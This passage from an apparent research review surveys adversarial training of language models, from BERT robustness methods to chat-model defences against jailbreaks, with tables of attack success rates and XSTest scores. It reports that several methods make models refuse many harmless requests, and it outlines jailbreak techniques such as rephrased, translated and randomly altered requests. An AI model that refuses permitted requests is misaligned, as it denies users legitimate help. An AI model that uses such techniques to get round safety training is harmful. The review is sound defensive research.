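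All three papers include MNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. MNLI has one test set from the same genres of writing as the training data and another from different genres. The table gives BERT-base's accuracy in percent. The results in the first two rows come from the official test server, and the rest come from the development sets.

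| Training | Same genres | New genres |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, FreeLB comparison | 84.6 | 83.4 |
| FreeLB | 85.7 | 84.6 |
| Standard, SMART comparison | 84.5 | 84.4 |
| SMART | 85.6 | 86.0 |
| Standard pretraining, about as long as ALUM | 85.0 | 84.8 |
| ALUM pretraining | 85.8 | 86.1 |

Each method improves accuracy on both sets, and by slightly more on the new genres. But the shift is mild, as the standard models lose at most 1.2 points there. ALUM also raised scores for finding names of genes and diseases in biomedical text by 0.8 to 2.3 points. However, that comparison has no baseline with the longer standard pretraining, and the models were fine-tuned on biomedical examples.

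ALUM improved results on two harder tests. Accuracy rose from 47.8% to 50.1% on ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool models, and the score rose from 56.2 to 60.4 on a reading test with distracting sentences added. Both tests contain deliberately misleading text, so they do not measure robustness to accidental noise.

The worst-case search accounts for only part of these gains. On RTE, a small task similar to MNLI, SMART raised accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2%, but a version without the adversarial penalty still reached 70.8%, because limiting the weight updates prevented most of the overfitting. The adversarial penalty mattered more on MNLI, which has far more training data, and removing it lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 84.8%.

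Liu and colleagues suggest that text differs from vision because pretraining uses unlabeled data and because perturbed embeddings may stay closer to realistic inputs than perturbed pixels do, but they tested neither explanation. The size of the perturbations probably matters too. SMART and ALUM use a tiny radius and keep the loss on unperturbed text. AdvProp likewise trained on both clean and slightly perturbed images, and it raised accuracy on clean ImageNet images.

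Recent results are still mixed. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that adversarial training of models that rank or score text often improves both robustness and ordinary performance. But training on embedding perturbations or token swaps did not reliably protect the models against attacks that inserted extra content.

### Chat models and harmless requests

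Adversarial training of chat models has a different goal. An image classifier should keep the same label when the image changes, while a chat model should refuse a harmful request however someone words it. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, train with a loss of this form:

$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

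Here x is a harmful request, y is a refusal and ŷ is a harmful answer. The attack searches for a change δ to the embeddings that makes ŷ more likely. The first two terms train the model to refuse anyway, and the third trains it on ordinary conversations (x_u, y_u) so that it does not refuse everything. In this method, called continuous adversarial training (CAT), the search takes ten steps and keeps δ within a radius of 5 to 10% of the average size of an embedding.

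Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturb the activations of four layers spread through the model. Without attacks, training Llama3-8B to refuse harmful requests left its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, almost unchanged at 63.9%. Adding embedding and latent attacks to that training lowered the score to 61.3%. The model still answered 99.8% of the harmless requests that GPT-4 had written to resemble the harmful ones.

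Other tests show a much larger downside. *MixAT* (2025) compares several methods on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to reveal unnecessary refusals. The paper's own method, also called MixAT, trains on rephrased harmful requests and perturbs their embeddings. The table gives scores in percent, including those from MT-Bench, which rates the quality of open-ended answers. The last column is the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeded.

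| Model and training | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, original | 60.8 | 73.3 | 98.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama3-8B, CAT | 58.0 | 65.7 | 48.4 | 82.5 |
| Llama3-8B, latent (released model) | 58.3 | 67.3 | 63.6 | 40.0 |
| Llama3-8B, rephrased requests only | 60.2 | 58.6 | 84.4 | 70.0 |
| Llama3-8B, MixAT | 59.1 | 55.6 | 40.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, original | 81.1 | 85.4 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
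| Qwen2.5-32B, CAT | 79.7 | 72.4 | 42.0 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, rephrased requests only | 80.8 | 71.6 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MixAT | 80.7 | 70.3 | 47.2 | 7.5 |

MMLU scores fall by less than three points in every case, while the share of harmless requests answered falls by as much as 58 points. Xhonneux's group explains that MMLU can fail to detect the problem because researchers usually run it without the chat template, the formatting that marks a user's message. Without the template, the model may not behave as it would in a conversation. MT-Bench uses the template, and its scores fall by 6 to 18 points.

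Perturbing embeddings seems to cause much of the refusal of harmless requests. Both models answer far more harmless requests when trained only on rephrased requests than when trained with CAT, although the two methods also differ in the number of training steps. This may be because perturbing the embeddings of a harmful request produces embeddings close to those of similarly worded harmless requests, so the model learns to refuse both.

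A model can also learn to refuse a style of writing. R2D2 is an earlier method that trains on harmful requests with text added by an attack. Xhonneux and colleagues found that an R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", probably because the harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands. Polite wording also got it to answer harmful requests it otherwise refused. In the *MixAT* tests, the R2D2 model answered 33.6% of the XSTest requests, compared with 98.8% for the original Zephyr-7B, although their MMLU scores were almost equal.

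*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) also reports more refusals after adversarial training. Llama3-8B answered 66.0% of XSTest requests before training and 44 to 46% after it, across four methods. (The original model scored 98.0% in the other study, so the two sets of XSTest figures are not comparable.) Its MMLU score stayed between 61% and 64%. With the paper's own method, distributional adversarial training, attacks succeeded on 36% of harmful requests, compared with 77 to 94% for the other three methods. Llama3-8B refused no more often with this method than with CAT, but Qwen2.5-14B answered 46.4% of XSTest requests with it, compared with 54.4% with CAT and 74.8% before adversarial training.

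Researchers can partly control how much usefulness a model loses through adversarial training. Xhonneux's group found that training with a larger perturbation radius made a small Gemma model harder to attack but lowered its MMLU score. CAT and MixAT store their changes as a separate addition to the original weights, so researchers can also shrink that addition after training. In the *MixAT* experiments on Zephyr-7B, keeping 50 to 100% of the addition gave good protection with little loss of usefulness, while enlarging it caused many more refusals. Scaling the addition resembles averaging the weights of clean and robust image classifiers.

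Safety does not always require frequent refusals. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) finds almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often 21 language models refuse harmless requests and how often they comply with harmful ones. But the models differ in many ways, so the result does not show what happens when a developer strengthens adversarial training in one model. *AdvChain* (2025) trains reasoning models to recover from mistakes in chains of reasoning, rather than perturbing their embeddings. It reports fewer unnecessary refusals than with conventional safety training, and one model's score on a mathematics test barely changed, from 92.8% to 93.4%.

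### Rephrased requests and other languages

People naturally write requests in different tenses and languages, but a model that refuses a harmful request in English may answer it in another language. Hu and colleagues attribute such failures to a lack of variety in the training requests. The inner search in adversarial training covers inputs close to each training request, but not requests worded very differently.

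The method uses a second language model to generate many prompts that could lead to a given harmful answer, then applies CAT to those prompts. Increasing the number of prompts per answer from 1 to 16 lowered the success rate of an attack that used the same kind of generator from 54% to 22%. Training on the generated prompts without embedding perturbations protected against that attack but not against several others. The main tests do not include translated or past-tense requests, so they don't show whether the method fixes the failures that motivated it.

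Tests in several languages mostly cover defenses other than adversarial training. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six models in ten languages and found that the success of simple defenses depended on the language and the model. *AnchorRep* (2026) tested a defense that changes a model's internal representations, using only English examples to identify the model's internal signal for refusal. In a manual check of answers to 100 harmful requests, the defense lowered the share of harmful answers from Mistral-7B from 5% to 0% in English, from 12% to 2% in Spanish and from 5% to 2% in Chinese. Neither result shows whether adversarial training makes a model better or worse at answering harmless questions in other languages.

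### Typos and noisy text

Ordinary typos lower language models' accuracy. *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) found that keyboard mistakes hurt BERT on sentiment analysis and question answering, especially when they fell in informative words. Hitting the wrong key did more harm than adding or leaving out a letter. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) collected more than 40,000 real typos from Wikipedia's editing history and found that every model it tested was vulnerable to them across six languages. Both studies compare existing models on natural noise, but neither compares adversarial training with standard training.

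The main results for the adversarial training methods FreeLB, SMART and ALUM cover ordinary benchmarks and deliberately difficult datasets, and those for adversarially trained chat models cover benchmarks, harmless requests and attacks. None of these results include accuracy on ordinary questions with accidental typos. Published tests of this kind on adversarially trained chat models seem to be very rare or nonexistent.

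Training on random noise is simpler than adversarial training, as it was for images. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) cites evidence that training on noisy text reduces the damage from noise. According to *Robust Encodings*, earlier experiments found that adversarial training with attacks on the text itself offered little more protection than training on random changes. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes adversarial training that either adds harmful misspellings to the training data or perturbs the model's internal numbers. Training on harmful misspellings comes closer to including typos in the perturbation set, but *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the benefit of adversarial training only for the types of attack used in training.

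*HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a competition entry, also found no advantage in FreeLB over a simpler consistency penalty that takes less compute. The team used FreeLB to make a logical reasoning model less sensitive to grammatical noise and irrelevant statements. The model scored 57.53 in the competition's ranking with either method, so the team did not use FreeLB for its larger model. That score does not measure accuracy on noisy text separately.

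For chat models, the closest evidence comes from an attack that repeats a harmful request with random changes until the model complies. In Hu and colleagues' tests, it succeeded on 99% of requests against the original Llama3-8B and on none after CAT or latent adversarial training. But a model that refused every unusual message would resist the attack equally well, and the study did not check whether the models still answered harmless requests with the same changes.

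*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) introduces FineWeb10B-C, a test that researchers could use to make the missing comparison between adversarial and standard training. Much like ImageNet-C, it is a fixed collection of corrupted data, in this case web text with four kinds of typo at five severities. The score is perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the text. The paper uses the test to compare optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's weights.
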